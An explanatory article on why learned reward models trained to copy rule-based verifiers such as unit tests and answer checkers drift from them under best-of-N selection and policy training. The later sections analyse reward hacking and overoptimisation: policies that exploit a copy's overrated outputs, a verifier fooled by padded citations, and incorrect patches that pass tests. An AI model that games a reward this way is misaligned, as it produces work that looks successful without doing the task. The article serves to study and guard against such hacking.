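# How learned reward models drift from the rule-based verifiers they imitate

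## What does it mean to train a reward model to imitate a rule-based verifier?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs. Each output receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that outputs with high rewards become more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. When the policy is a language model, it defines a probability distribution over its possible replies to a prompt.

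When only people can judge an output, such as a summary or a piece of advice, developers usually supply the reward with a reward model, a neural network trained to predict human preferences. When a computer can judge the output, an ordinary program can supply the reward instead. This program is called a rule-based verifier, or rule for short, and R is the score it returns.

The most familiar rule is the answer checker. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used one to train a reasoning model on maths problems. The model has to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that a program can find it and compare it with the correct one. For code, the usual rule is a set of unit tests, short programs that run the submitted code on chosen inputs and check the output. The fixed signal metric is less well known outside audio engineering. PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) compares a processed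 recording with the clean original and returns a score between −0.5 and 4.5 that correlates well with human listeners' ratings. It is far more complicated than comparing two answers, but it is still a fixed program, so the same pair of recordings always gets the same score.

Many rules add several scores, called components, into a composite reward. DeepSeek-AI summed an accuracy reward and a format reward with equal weight, where the format reward was for placing reasoning inside designated tags. It later added a component for the proportion of words in the intended language. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, lists accuracy, format and length as the typical components.

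### Why copy a program that already exists?

Sometimes developers train a neural network on the rule's scores and use the network in place of the rule. We call this network the copy and its score R̂. The rule's score is correct by definition, so the copy can at best match it. Developers' reasons for using a copy anyway differ from field to field.

One reason to imitate a verifier is that running it can take a lot of time and compute. To test a change to a real software project, a machine has to set up the project with every library it depends on, usually inside a Docker container (a sealed package holding a program and everything it needs to run), and then run the tests. Reinforcement learning repeats this for every attempt the policy makes. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) replaces the containers with language models that predict the test results. Even on contest-style problems,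 where execution is lighter, *CodeScaler* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a tenfold reduction in latency compared with methods that pick the best of several programs by running tests.

A speech enhancement network learns by gradient descent, which requires knowing how the score would change if the output changed slightly. PESQ is not fully differentiable, so Fu, Liao and Tsao (2019), in *Learning with Learned Loss Function*, trained a second network, Quality-Net, to approximate it and used its gradients to train the enhancement network. Some earlier teams had instead used reinforcement learning with the original PESQ, since that needs only the score of each sampled output.

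Pass/fail scores are also sparse, and they make it hard to tell one failed attempt from another (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-RM*). How much this hurts training depends on the algorithm. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek-AI used, draws a group of outputs for the same prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If every output in a group fails, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. A learned copy of the verifier that scores one failure 0.2 and another 0.3 gives the policy a difference to learn from.

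Finally, the rule may not be available where the developer wants a score. Zhu and colleagues had about 24,000 contest problems with verified tests and wanted to train on problems without any. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from public code repositories without requiring that the projects build in a container. Earlier teams had required this and had to discard many such tasks. People who ask a model a question because they need the answer also have no answer key to check it against. In a milder case, *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes a reward model trained on pass/fail results because some problems had too few tests for the raw result to be reliable.

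A developer who copies PESQ for its gradients wants R̂ to equal R everywhere, but one who copies unit tests because they are sparse or thin hopes that R̂ will differ from R in useful ways. If R̂ gives 0.3 to a program that fails its tests, that is strictly an error of 0.3, even though it may be the kind of difference the second developer wants.

### How developers make a copy

The first step is to collect outputs for the rule-based verifier to score. Fu and colleagues used noisy speech and speech of the same kind that an existing enhancement model had cleaned. Sun and colleagues ran coding agents on public tasks that had containers. Zhu and colleagues saved the programs that a policy wrote during an ordinary reinforcement learning run against real tests, so their collection included everything from early failures to late successes. The choice of outputs matters because the reward model learns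 the rule's behaviour only from them, and any output unlike them is off-distribution.

Next the developers run the rule on each output and store the output with its score. Then they fit the network, and here practice varies with the kind of score. For a continuous score the natural choice is regression, which minimises the mean squared error

(1/n) Σ (R̂(xᵢ) − R(xᵢ))²

over the n stored outputs. Fu and colleagues did this with a convolutional network that reads spectrograms. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, did it with something much humbler, a ridge regression (a linear fit that penalises large weights) on surface and syntactic features of Python code, using 1,600 programs whose tests they had run.

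When the verifier's score is pass or fail, the reward model is trained as a classifier. Shum and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to read an agent's whole attempt and answer YES or NO. They used P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)), a number between 0 and 1, as the score. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) used the same formula in *R2E-Gym*. The reward model in *SWE-World* instead writes a predicted test report before giving its verdict, and its inputs include a correct solution that the coding agent never sees.

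Zhu and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs of programs for the same problem, where one program, c⁺, passed every test and the other, c⁻, failed at least one. Training increases the probability σ(R̂(c⁺) − R̂(c⁻)), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. They also used programs written for other problems as negatives. A reward model trained this way learns to rank programs. Adding 5 to all its scores would not change how well it fits the pairs, so the scores have no natural zero and can't be translated directly into R.

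Before using the copy, developers test it on held-out outputs. If the verifier gives verdicts, they count how often the copy agrees with it. The larger of the two copies in *SWE-World* matched the real tests on 77% of held-out attempts. If the verifier gives continuous scores, developers usually compute a correlation. For a composite reward, they can compute one correlation for the total or run a per-component correlation check, which computes one for each term. The held-out outputs normally come from systems not yet trained against the copy.

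If the result looks good enough, the developers freeze the network's weights and use R̂ as the reward. Some later refit the network, which means they use the rule to score a sample of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the network on that sample.

### Two gaps

Suppose a designer wants a function that returns the median of a list, and writes three tests: [1, 3, 2] should give 2, [5] should give 5, and [4, 1, 9] should give 4. One candidate program sorts the list and returns the middle element. It passes all three tests, so R = 1. But every test list has an odd length, and the program is wrong on a list of four numbers, so the designer would not have wanted to reward it. A second candidate has tidy, well-commented code that treats odd and even lengths separately, but it doesn't sort the list. It fails on [1, 3, 2], so R = 0. A reward model trained to imitate these verdicts might well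 give it 0.9 if many of the tidy programs in its training data passed.

The first program exposes a gap between what the designer wants and the rule. The second exposes a gap between the rule and the copy. If W is the score the designer would give on reflection, the whole discrepancy splits neatly:

R̂ − W = (R̂ − R) + (R − W).

Many papers study R − W. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors. For example, a checker may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and for 28.5% of sampled software tasks, an attack found a known-incorrect patch that passed the tests. Training a reward model to copy the verifier more accurately does not fix these errors. A perfect copy of the three median tests would reward the first program just as the tests do.

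Drift is the growth of the other term, R̂ − R, as someone optimises outputs for R̂. The two terms can have opposite signs, so a copy that departs from the rule may be closer to what the designer wants. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* relied on this possibility. But the gap is a problem for anyone who copied the rule because they trusted it.

### Optimisation pressure

How far R̂ diverges from R depends on the optimisation pressure, which is how strongly someone optimises against R̂. This pressure takes three main forms.

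The simplest way to optimize against the copy is best-of-N sampling, which draws N candidates from the policy, scores each with the copy, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N adds optimization pressure without changing the policy.

Policy-gradient training, the family to which GRPO belongs, does change the policy. At each step the algorithm samples outputs and shifts probability towards those with higher R̂. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy π₀, and they measure the distance by the KL divergence,

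KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[ln π(y) − ln π₀(y)], with y drawn from the trained policy π.

The KL divergence is zero when the policies π and π₀ are identical. If π always gives one particular answer to which π₀ gave a probability of 1/100, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The training objective is then E[R̂] − β·KL, where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a constraint instead, maximising the expected R̂ while keeping the divergence at or below some K. The effect of the penalty depends on the reference policy. DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference policy with the current one every 400 steps, so its penalty kept the policy close to a recent version of itself but set no fixed limit on how far it could move over the whole of training.

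Gradient ascent on the input needs no policy. If the output is a list of numbers, such as a waveform or the dimensions of a part, and the copy is differentiable, one can compute how R̂ changes with each number and repeatedly adjust them all to increase R̂, using x ← x + η∇R̂(x), where η is a small step size. Quality-Net's use in speech enhancement is similar, but the gradient passes through the copy to the weights of the network that produced the speech.

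The number of candidates, the number of steps and KL divergence all measure optimization pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute the KL divergence of best-of-N as ln N − (N − 1)/N. This is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than the number of candidates. Gao et al. also warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, since reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar effect.

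Drift can occur while the policy is still improving. Suppose its outputs average 0.40 on both R̂ and R at the start of training, and later average 0.60 on R̂ and 0.50 on R. The outputs have improved, but the gap between the two scores has grown by 0.10. If further training raises R̂ to 0.70 and lowers R to 0.30, the run has reached overoptimisation, the stage at which R̂ keeps rising while R stalls or falls.

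### Measuring the gap, and what counts as a copy

The gap between the copy and the rule is easy to measure throughout training. R is the output of a program, so an experimenter can run that program on the policy's outputs at any step and compare the result with the copy's score. Human judgements are much harder to collect that often, and Gao and colleagues said they used an artificial judge because human labels are expensive. While Reddy M and Karmakar trained policies against a copy of unit tests, they also ran the real tests on every output and logged the results, but did not use them in training.

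Subtracting R from R̂ requires a common scale, which a copy trained on pairwise comparisons does not have. For those copies, experimenters have to compare rankings or check whether R keeps rising as R̂ does. A harder problem arises when a developer built the copy because no tests exist. There is then no R to subtract, and the developer can only guess the size of the drift from tasks that do have tests.

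Only some of the evidence on drift comes from copies of programs, and that evidence bears directly on the question. Quality-Net is a strict copy, a network fitted to the output of a fixed program and then used in its place. The code reward models in *SWE-World*, *CodeScaler*, *SWE-RM*, *R2E-Gym* and *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, which learned from the results of running tests, are also strict copies, as is the ridge regression of Reddy M and Karmakar.

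Gao and colleagues studied a similar setup, in which smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the preferences of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion. They could compute the gold score for any output, just as one can run a program, which makes their results useful here. But a neural network's score probably changes more gradually from one text to the next than a test suite's, where a single wrong character can turn a 1 into a 0. The general shape of their curves is therefore a safer guide to reward models that imitate programs than the specific numbers are.

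Judges that supplement a rule are further from imitating it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a study of maths verifiers, a language model works with a rule-based checker to catch correct answers that the checker wrongly rejects. The model compares a candidate answer with the reference answer and decides whether they are equivalent. When judge and checker disagree, the experimenter cannot tell from R̂ − R which is wrong, and needs a third standard to find out. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* compares two otherwise identical training runs, one that refitted the copy on real test results and one that refitted it on a language model's estimates of those results. Only refitting on real results kept the copy tied to the rule.

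## Why does training on the rule's scores not reproduce the rule?

If the learned reward model gave every possible output the same score as the rule, the difference between their scores, R̂ − R, would stay at zero however much optimisation was applied against the reward model. Drift therefore starts from errors the reward model already has when its training ends, and optimisation then steers towards outputs where those errors occur.

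Even a training loss of zero would guarantee only that the learned reward model matches the rule on the training outputs, and in practice the loss usually stays above zero.

### Reading code instead of running it

If a function computes the 1,000th term of a sequence in a loop but starts from the wrong value, a unit test catches the mistake by running the loop. A network that scores the program's text has to predict the result of those thousand steps with a fixed number of layers. The reward model in *SWE-World* writes out a predicted test report before its verdict, so it can work through more steps, but still far fewer than a computer executing the code. It is much easier to learn which features usually accompany a pass, such as familiar idioms or careful handling of empty lists.

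The learned model's input can also omit information that determines the verdict. If two programs produce identical inputs to the model but one passes and the other fails, the model must give both the same score, and the squared error is lowest at 0.5. More training data would not remove this error. The ridge regression of Reddy M and Karmakar has this limit because its inputs were surface and syntactic features of the code.

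### Most possible outputs are missing from the training data

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still vastly outnumber any training set, so many different scoring functions fit the same stored scores. For example, if every stored program that passed the three median tests from the previous section called Python's sorting function and no failing program did, then "sorts the list" would fit the data as well as "returns the median". A program that sorts the list and returns its first element could then get a high score from the copy and 0 from the rule.

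Engineers who replace simulators and other numerical programs with neural networks have met the same problem. In *Turaco*, Renda, Ding and Carbin (2023) describe a network trained on inputs that rarely sent the original program down some of its branches. The network's predictions were highly inaccurate for inputs that did take those branches. A held-out test can easily miss such errors because developers usually draw the test inputs from the same source as the training inputs.

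### Rare cases barely move the average

Suppose a composite reward subtracts 1 when a program makes a forbidden system call, and one stored program in 1,000 does so. A learned copy that ignores the penalty adds 0.001 to its mean squared error. Cutting its error on ordinary programs from 0.05 to 0.03 would lower the mean squared error by 0.0016. Training can therefore reduce the loss more by making this small improvement on ordinary programs than by learning the penalty.

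Renda and colleagues tried to correct for this by choosing training inputs more carefully. In one example, a graphics program computes a pixel's brightness, with separate branches for night, twilight and day. They assumed that these made up 50%, 10% and 40% of inputs. The daytime formula is harder to learn, so they drew 49.1% of their samples from day, 14.0% from twilight and 36.9% from night. This lowered the average error by 15% compared with sampling each branch as often as it occurs. Across a range of real programs, the method lowered error by about 5%, but for some classes of program it raised error by up to 500%.

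Their method still weights each branch of the rule by its expected frequency, so a branch that almost never occurs gets few samples. This is sensible only if the branch stays rare once the learned reward model is in use.

### Thresholds get rounded off

Many rules contain a sharp limit. Suppose a rule gives 1 to replies of up to 1,000 tokens and 0 to longer ones, and the copy has learned a smooth version,

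R̂ = σ((1000 − length)/20),

where σ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Over lengths spread evenly from 0 to 2,000 tokens, the correlation between copy and rule is 0.99. But a reply of 1,010 tokens gets 0.38 from the copy and 0 from the rule. The errors are all close to the limit, which is where a policy will end up if longer replies earn more on some other component.

A network with large enough weights could make the step almost vertical, but gradient descent tends to fit smooth patterns before sharp ones, which is known as spectral bias. *Fourier Residual Networks Achieve Spectral Accuracy for Discontinuous Functions* (2026) gives this as one important reason why trained networks are less accurate than they could be in theory. It also notes that researchers have seen ripples in a network's output near sharp transitions. Just inside the limit, a ripple could raise the copy's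 score above 1, the highest score the rule can return.

Renda and colleagues avoided the problem by training one network per branch and using the original program to decide which network to apply. That works when the branch condition is quick to check, as it is for the height of the sun, but it's little use to someone who built a copy to avoid running the program.

### Training can miss a solution that the network could hold

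Multiplication is an exact rule that a small network can represent but may not learn. Bai, Pres and colleagues trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with two layers and four attention heads to multiply four-digit numbers (*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, 2025). When they trained it only on questions and answers, it soon got the outer digits right but stalled on the middle ones, and it got under 1% of the products right. A 12-layer network stalled in the same way. The same two-layer architecture reached 100% when the training examples at first included the intermediate steps, which the team then removed a few at a time.

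Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependency, meaning that a middle digit of the product depends on many digits far away in the input. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) argues instead that the dependency comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei laid out the partial products on a grid, so that each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters, trained on numbers of up to 6 bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers without an error in the tests. Five other architectures also learned to predict a single step perfectly during training, but their accuracy fell to zero on longer numbers. A perfect training score is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a rule that carries over to longer numbers. On either explanation, the networks had enough capacity.

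Theorists have studied a more extreme case, parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an even number of 1s. A function's sensitivity on a string is the number of single-bit flips that change its answer. Any flip changes parity, so its sensitivity always equals the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, proved that when a transformer computes such a function on long inputs, tiny random changes to its weights usually turn it into a much less sensitive function. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that for long inputs a randomly initialised transformer almost surely has many strings on which no single flip changes its answer. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it have zero volume in the space of possible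 weights, and random initialisation almost surely misses them. In experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

The theorem also rules out, for long enough inputs, a function that returns the first bit, even though Hahn and Rofin list it among the functions that transformers learn well in practice. A test suite's verdict also differs from parity in being insensitive almost everywhere, since most failing programs still fail after a one-character change. The verdict is sensitive in the small region around programs that pass, where many one-character changes make them fail. If the bias against sensitive functions applies to code, a learned copy should be least reliable in that region, which is where a successful policy has to work.

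### Matching the teacher and being right

Knowledge distillation tests imitation more cleanly than training a network to imitate a program, which the network may be unable to represent. In distillation, developers train one network, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. If the two have the same architecture, the student can represent the teacher because it could have the same weights.

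*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes fidelity, how closely a student matches its teacher's predictions, from generalisation, how well it predicts new data. Earlier work had often conflated the two. On handwritten digits, a small student with enough training images matched a teacher with the same architecture on over 99% of test images. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a larger student matched a teacher with the same architecture on fewer than 80%, even with many synthetic images added to its training data. Adding these images raised the student's fidelity but lowered its accuracy, because the student had started out more accurate than its teacher.

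Stanton and colleagues found that students did not match their teachers even on the training images. Those images may also have failed to determine the teacher's behaviour elsewhere, but this was the smaller problem. Richer data helped only modestly, with a best result of 86% in an experiment that used an ensemble of five networks as the teacher. In a simplified version with a smaller network, agreement on the training images was 79% after 300 passes through the data and 83% after 5,000. The researchers then started the student from a blend of the teacher's weights and random ones. Agreement reached nearly 100% when the teacher's weights made up 37.5% of the blend, but at 25% or less the student settled on a worse solution. A perfect solution therefore existed, but gradient descent from a random start did not reach it.

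In one of their controls, students trained to imitate a different teacher often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as that teacher's own students did. Much of this agreement arose because student and teacher were both right. Similarly, a network that judges code well will often agree with a test suite whose scores it has never seen. A high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that a copy has learned the peculiarities of its own rule.

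Later work found that the mismatch is partly systematic. In *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023) compared teacher and student confidence on individual examples and found that students exaggerate their teachers' confidence levels. For example, where an image classifier was unsure, its student was often even less sure, including when both had the same architecture. They traced the effect to gradient descent, which fits the strongest patterns in the data first, a bias that distillation strengthens. Unlike random noise, these errors do not cancel out over many outputs.

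Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested distillation on language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters across 19 tasks. Distillation improved the smaller models' average performance by up to 10%, but the student models that agreed most with their teachers did not reliably perform best. On one set of arithmetic problems, the correlation between agreement and performance was −0.63.

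Training a student on a teacher's outputs usually brings it closer to the teacher. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tests this on networks that classify sprays of particles from collisions. Distillation reduced the KL divergence from teacher to student in all 30 pairs of the main comparison, by more than half on average. But a transformer with only a thousand parameters ended up as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

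Most of this literature treats a student model that outperforms its teacher as a success, but a developer who trusts the rule and wants a faster version of it would consider that a failure of imitation.

### Teacher hacking

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens when a teacher is itself an imperfect imitation, using a chain of three language models. An oracle with 3 billion parameters defined correct behaviour. A smaller teacher and student both learned from a limited number of the oracle's replies, 25,000 in the summarisation task. The student then trained to match the teacher on 200,000 prompts. The oracle corresponds to the rule, the teacher to the copy and the student to the policy.

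The team measured the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on held-out prompts. They call it teacher hacking when training brings the student closer to the teacher but further from the oracle. In overfitting, by contrast, the student would stop improving on held-out prompts even by the teacher's standard.

When the student trained for 50 passes on a fixed set of teacher replies, its distance from the oracle fell and then rose, while its distance from the teacher kept falling. This later rise did not happen when the teacher or the student generated fresh replies for every batch. Stopping after one to three passes over the fixed set also prevented it. For a fixed set of a given size, using more varied prompts reduced the rise, as did collecting two or three replies per prompt instead of one.

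The experiment also suggested that developers who have no oracle could watch for hacking by plotting the distance from the teacher against training time on log-log axes. With fresh replies, the distance fell along a straight line, which indicates a power law, but with fixed replies the curve departed from that line when hacking began.

The remedy only partly carries over to reward models. Tiapkin and colleagues trained the student to match all of the teacher's behaviour, whereas reinforcement learning moves a policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning also already generates fresh outputs at every step, and drift still occurs. The fresh replies in Tiapkin and colleagues' work contained no new information from the oracle, whereas refitting the reward model adds new scores from the rule.

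The result is more useful as advice on training the copy. If the teacher stands for the rule and the student for the copy, the distance between them measures how faithfully the copy reproduces the rule. Students trained with repeated passes over fixed data matched their teachers less closely on held-out prompts than students trained on fresh data. For a copied rule, getting fresh data means running the rule on new outputs.

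### Agreement on a dataset and agreement over a whole domain

A copy that agrees with the rule on all 512 outputs in a held-out test could still disagree with it on 0.6% of outputs, since a sample of 512 would miss disagreements that rare about one time in twenty. This bound holds only for outputs from the same source as the test outputs.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, found such near misses while extracting circuits, small parts of a language model that carry out one task, in this case choosing the closing quotation mark or bracket that matches the opening one. In a model the size of GPT-2, a bracket circuit that was exact on 256 prompts got 247 of 256 fresh prompts right. A bracket circuit selected on 512 prompts got 255 of 256 right. After selection on 768 prompts, the bracket circuit got all 512 fresh prompts right, but only because it kept all 144 of the model's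 attention heads. The quotation-mark circuit missed one fresh prompt in this round, after getting them all right in both earlier rounds.

If the domain is small enough, proof can replace sampling. In a separate experiment, Somani took circuits for tracking quotation marks and counting brackets, fitted a small network to each circuit's choices, and wrote a short program as a proposed explanation. A logic solver then searched a bounded domain for any input on which the program and the network differed. Such a solver either finds an input like this or proves that none exists.

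Both programs had matched every example used to select them. The solver proved that the bracket program matched its network over the whole domain, but it found a counterexample for the quotation-mark program. On the three-symbol input `!"!`, the network's closing mark was a single quotation mark and the program's was a double one.

In Somani's work, a program imitated a network, whereas a learned reward model is a network that imitates a program, but the check would work the same way in either direction. The obstacle is size, because at GPT-2 scale the unsimplified circuits were too complex for the solver. Somani obtained a proof only after replacing part of the model with a simpler program and limiting the claim to a list of 1,280 prompts. The solver had already found a counterexample outside that list.

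## Why does optimisation find the copy's errors, and how fast does drift grow?

The copy's errors appear in a held-out test about as often as they do in ordinary outputs. They appear far more often under optimisation, because it keeps the outputs the copy scores highest, and an output can score highly by being good or by being overrated. Economists call this the winner's curse. When many bidders estimate the value of the same object, the highest bid usually comes from someone who overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to best-of-N. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that the winner was chosen because of an error in its score.

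How much damage this does depends on how the errors are distributed.

### Gaussian errors slow the climb

Suppose that R and R̂ both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the policy's outputs, and that they are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ. Then every output satisfies

R = ρR̂ + √(1 − ρ²) Z,

where Z is standard Gaussian noise, independent of R̂. Best-of-N chooses by R̂ alone, so the choice carries no information about Z, and the winner's Z still averages 0. That leaves

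E[R of the winner] = ρ · E[max of N],

where E[max of N] is the expected largest value among N independent standard Gaussian draws.

For N = 16, this largest value averages 1.77. A developer who selects with the rule itself therefore gains 1.77 standard deviations of R, while one who selects with a copy at ρ = 0.8 gains 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.41. The second developer would need about 45 candidates to match the first developer's gain.

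The copy's score for the winner is 1.77, so the gap between R̂ and R is 0.35. The gap widens to 0.65 at N = 1,000 and to 0.97 at N = 1,000,000. E[max of N] grows roughly as √(2 ln N), and drift in this model grows at the same slow rate.

R also keeps growing as candidates are added, as long as ρ is positive, so the model predicts a slower climb but never a fall. Reddy M and Karmakar, who prove the formula, note this, and they found that ρ poorly predicted the size of the gain outside the Gaussian model. Gao and colleagues reached a similar result for noise that is independent of R, and concluded that some other kind of error must have caused the falls in their own data.

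*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that if everything is Gaussian, R grows without limit as the threshold on R̂ rises, even when the error is correlated with R, provided that R varies more than the error does. Among the outputs above the threshold, the correlation between R and R̂ shrinks to zero. The paper calls this case benign. The copy becomes nearly useless for ranking the best outputs, but those outputs are still very good.

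Part of the gap in the Gaussian model comes from putting both scores on the same scale. A copy fitted by squared error shrinks its predictions towards the average when they are uncertain. Ideally, the outputs it scores 0.6 would average 0.6 under the rule, and likewise for every other score, so best-of-N would produce no average gap at any N. R would still climb more slowly than if the outputs were selected with the rule itself. In practice, selection uses the highest scores, which have the fewest training outputs behind them.

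Some errors don't affect selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example R̂ = R + c. However large the constant c is, the copy ranks outputs in the same order as the rule, so best-of-N picks the same output.

### One output in 10,000

For the rule's score R to fall, the copy has to overrate outputs that the policy can produce. Suppose the copy matches the rule exactly except in one small region, which contains 1 in 10,000 of the policy's outputs. Outputs there have R = 0, which is the policy's average but well below what best-of-N normally returns. The copy overrates them by 5 standard deviations, so R̂ = 5.

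The correlation between R̂ and R over all outputs is still about 0.999, and a held-out test of 512 outputs would include none from the region about 95% of the time. But when a candidate does come from the region, it almost always gets the highest R̂ score.

| N | Chance of drawing from the region | Mean R̂ of the winner | Mean R of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.4 | 2.9 |
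| 10,000 | 63% | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 5.0 | 0.1 |

Both scores improve up to about 1,000 candidates. After that, R̂ keeps rising while R collapses. This is full overoptimisation, and it happens even though the copy would pass almost any correlation check.

Policy training reaches the region too. The policy that maximises E[R̂] − β·KL multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(R̂/β) and then rescales. The region's share of outputs rises from 0.01% to 0.9% with β = 1, 23% with β = 0.5 and 78% with β = 1/3. Mean R at these three settings is 0.99, 1.54 and 0.65, so a modest loosening of the penalty, from β = 0.5 to β = 1/3, leads from the best of these policies to the worst.

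The harm depends heavily on the direction of the error. If the copy underrated the region by 5 standard deviations instead, the correlation would be just as high, but best-of-N would never choose anything from the region and the developer would lose almost nothing. For this reason, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) records the sign of a verifier's average error as well as its size. It also measures selection error, the probability that a verifier scores the worse of two texts higher. One verifier, with a selection error of 21%, could not detect padding in explanations, so it scored texts that cited everything above texts that cited the right things. A policy trained against this verifier earned a nearly perfect reported reward while its true reward fell behind.

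### The worst case

The example is close to the worst that can happen for a copy with its average error. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely as it was before. The mean squared error on the selected outputs is therefore at most N times the mean squared error on ordinary ones, and it follows that

average gap ≤ √(N · MSE),

where MSE is the copy's mean squared error on outputs from the starting policy. In the example the MSE is 0.0025. At N = 100 the bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is only 0.05, but at N = 10,000 the bound is 5 and the gap is 3.2. So drift can grow as fast as √N, compared with √(ln N) in the Gaussian case, and a developer who knows only the MSE can't tell which applies.

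Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks roughly as 1/N, because a larger set of candidates is more likely to include a good one. The second is the same √(N · MSE) term. They also prove that the second term can reflect a real loss, by constructing cases in which the copy overrates responses that are rare under the starting policy.

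The number of candidates, N, that balances the two parts grows slowly as the copy improves. Ignoring logarithmic factors, N is proportional to the cube root of 1/MSE, so cutting the MSE by a factor of 1,000 raises N only tenfold. This is a worst-case guarantee, and many copies will do better.

### When the rule only passes or fails

A unit test or an answer checker returns 0 or 1, so R can't be Gaussian. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models best-of-N on such problems as a competition between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. The average scores of right and wrong answers determine which wins when there are few candidates, but the spreads of those scores take over when there are many, because the largest of many draws depends mostly on how far the distribution extends.

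In their Gaussian version, the copy's scores for right answers have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and its scores for wrong answers have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. If μ₁ > μ₂ but σ₂ > σ₁, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls to zero. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

N* = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2(σ₂ − σ₁)²) ).

Suppose the means differ by 1 and σ₁ = 1. Then N* is about 270,000 if σ₂ is 1.2, about 260 if σ₂ is 1.3, and 7 if σ₂ is 1.5. In the first case, few developers will notice a problem. The formula only roughly locates the peak, but a small change in the spread of the copy's scores for wrong answers can determine whether anyone sees a fall. Wrong answers may well have the wider spread in practice, since there are usually many more ways to be wrong than right.

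Accuracy can follow four patterns as N grows, according to Yano and colleagues. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues list the same four for the true reward in general, and state a theorem that it never has more than one turning point under best-of-N. They state this for any bounded R, which is too strong. Suppose outputs pass in the lower half of the copy's ranking, fail from there to the 99.9th percentile, pass from there to the 99.9999th, and fail above that. The pass rate would be 50% for one candidate, 1% for ten, 99% for 10,000 and almost zero for 100 million. The theorem does hold if the average R at each level of R̂ has at most one turning point as R̂ rises. A developer who sees R start to fall therefore can't be certain that it will keep falling, although it is reasonable to expect so.

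Performance can rise and then fall even when a real rule measures it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with known answers, Huang and colleagues found that best-of-N with a learned reward model first improved accuracy and then reduced it as N increased. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows the same pattern for several reward models. Both studies used existing reward models rather than copies of the answer checker. They show that selection can exploit a network's errors on checkable problems, but they provide little evidence about how soon it would exploit a copy's errors.

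### Heavy-tailed errors

A random variable X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. Suppose the copy's score is R̂ = R + X, where R is the verifier's score and X is the copy's error. If X is heavy-tailed and R is not, a very large R̂ almost always comes from a very large error on an output with an ordinary R.

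Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL penalty does not protect against this if R̂ is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, because some policies then combine an average R̂ as high as you like with a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

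A policy can raise its average R̂ by at least about 1 by moving a probability of 1/1,000 onto outputs that score above 1,000. If P(R̂ > x) = 1/x³, these outputs originally had a probability of one in a billion, and the move adds only about 0.001 × ln(1,000,000) ≈ 0.014 nats of KL divergence from the original policy. Moving one millionth of the probability onto outputs that score above a million raises the average by as much and adds about 0.00003 nats. With a standard Gaussian R̂, the first move would have added about 500 nats. Almost all of the policy's outputs are unchanged, so if R is light-tailed its average hardly moves, even though the rise in average R̂ looks like great progress.

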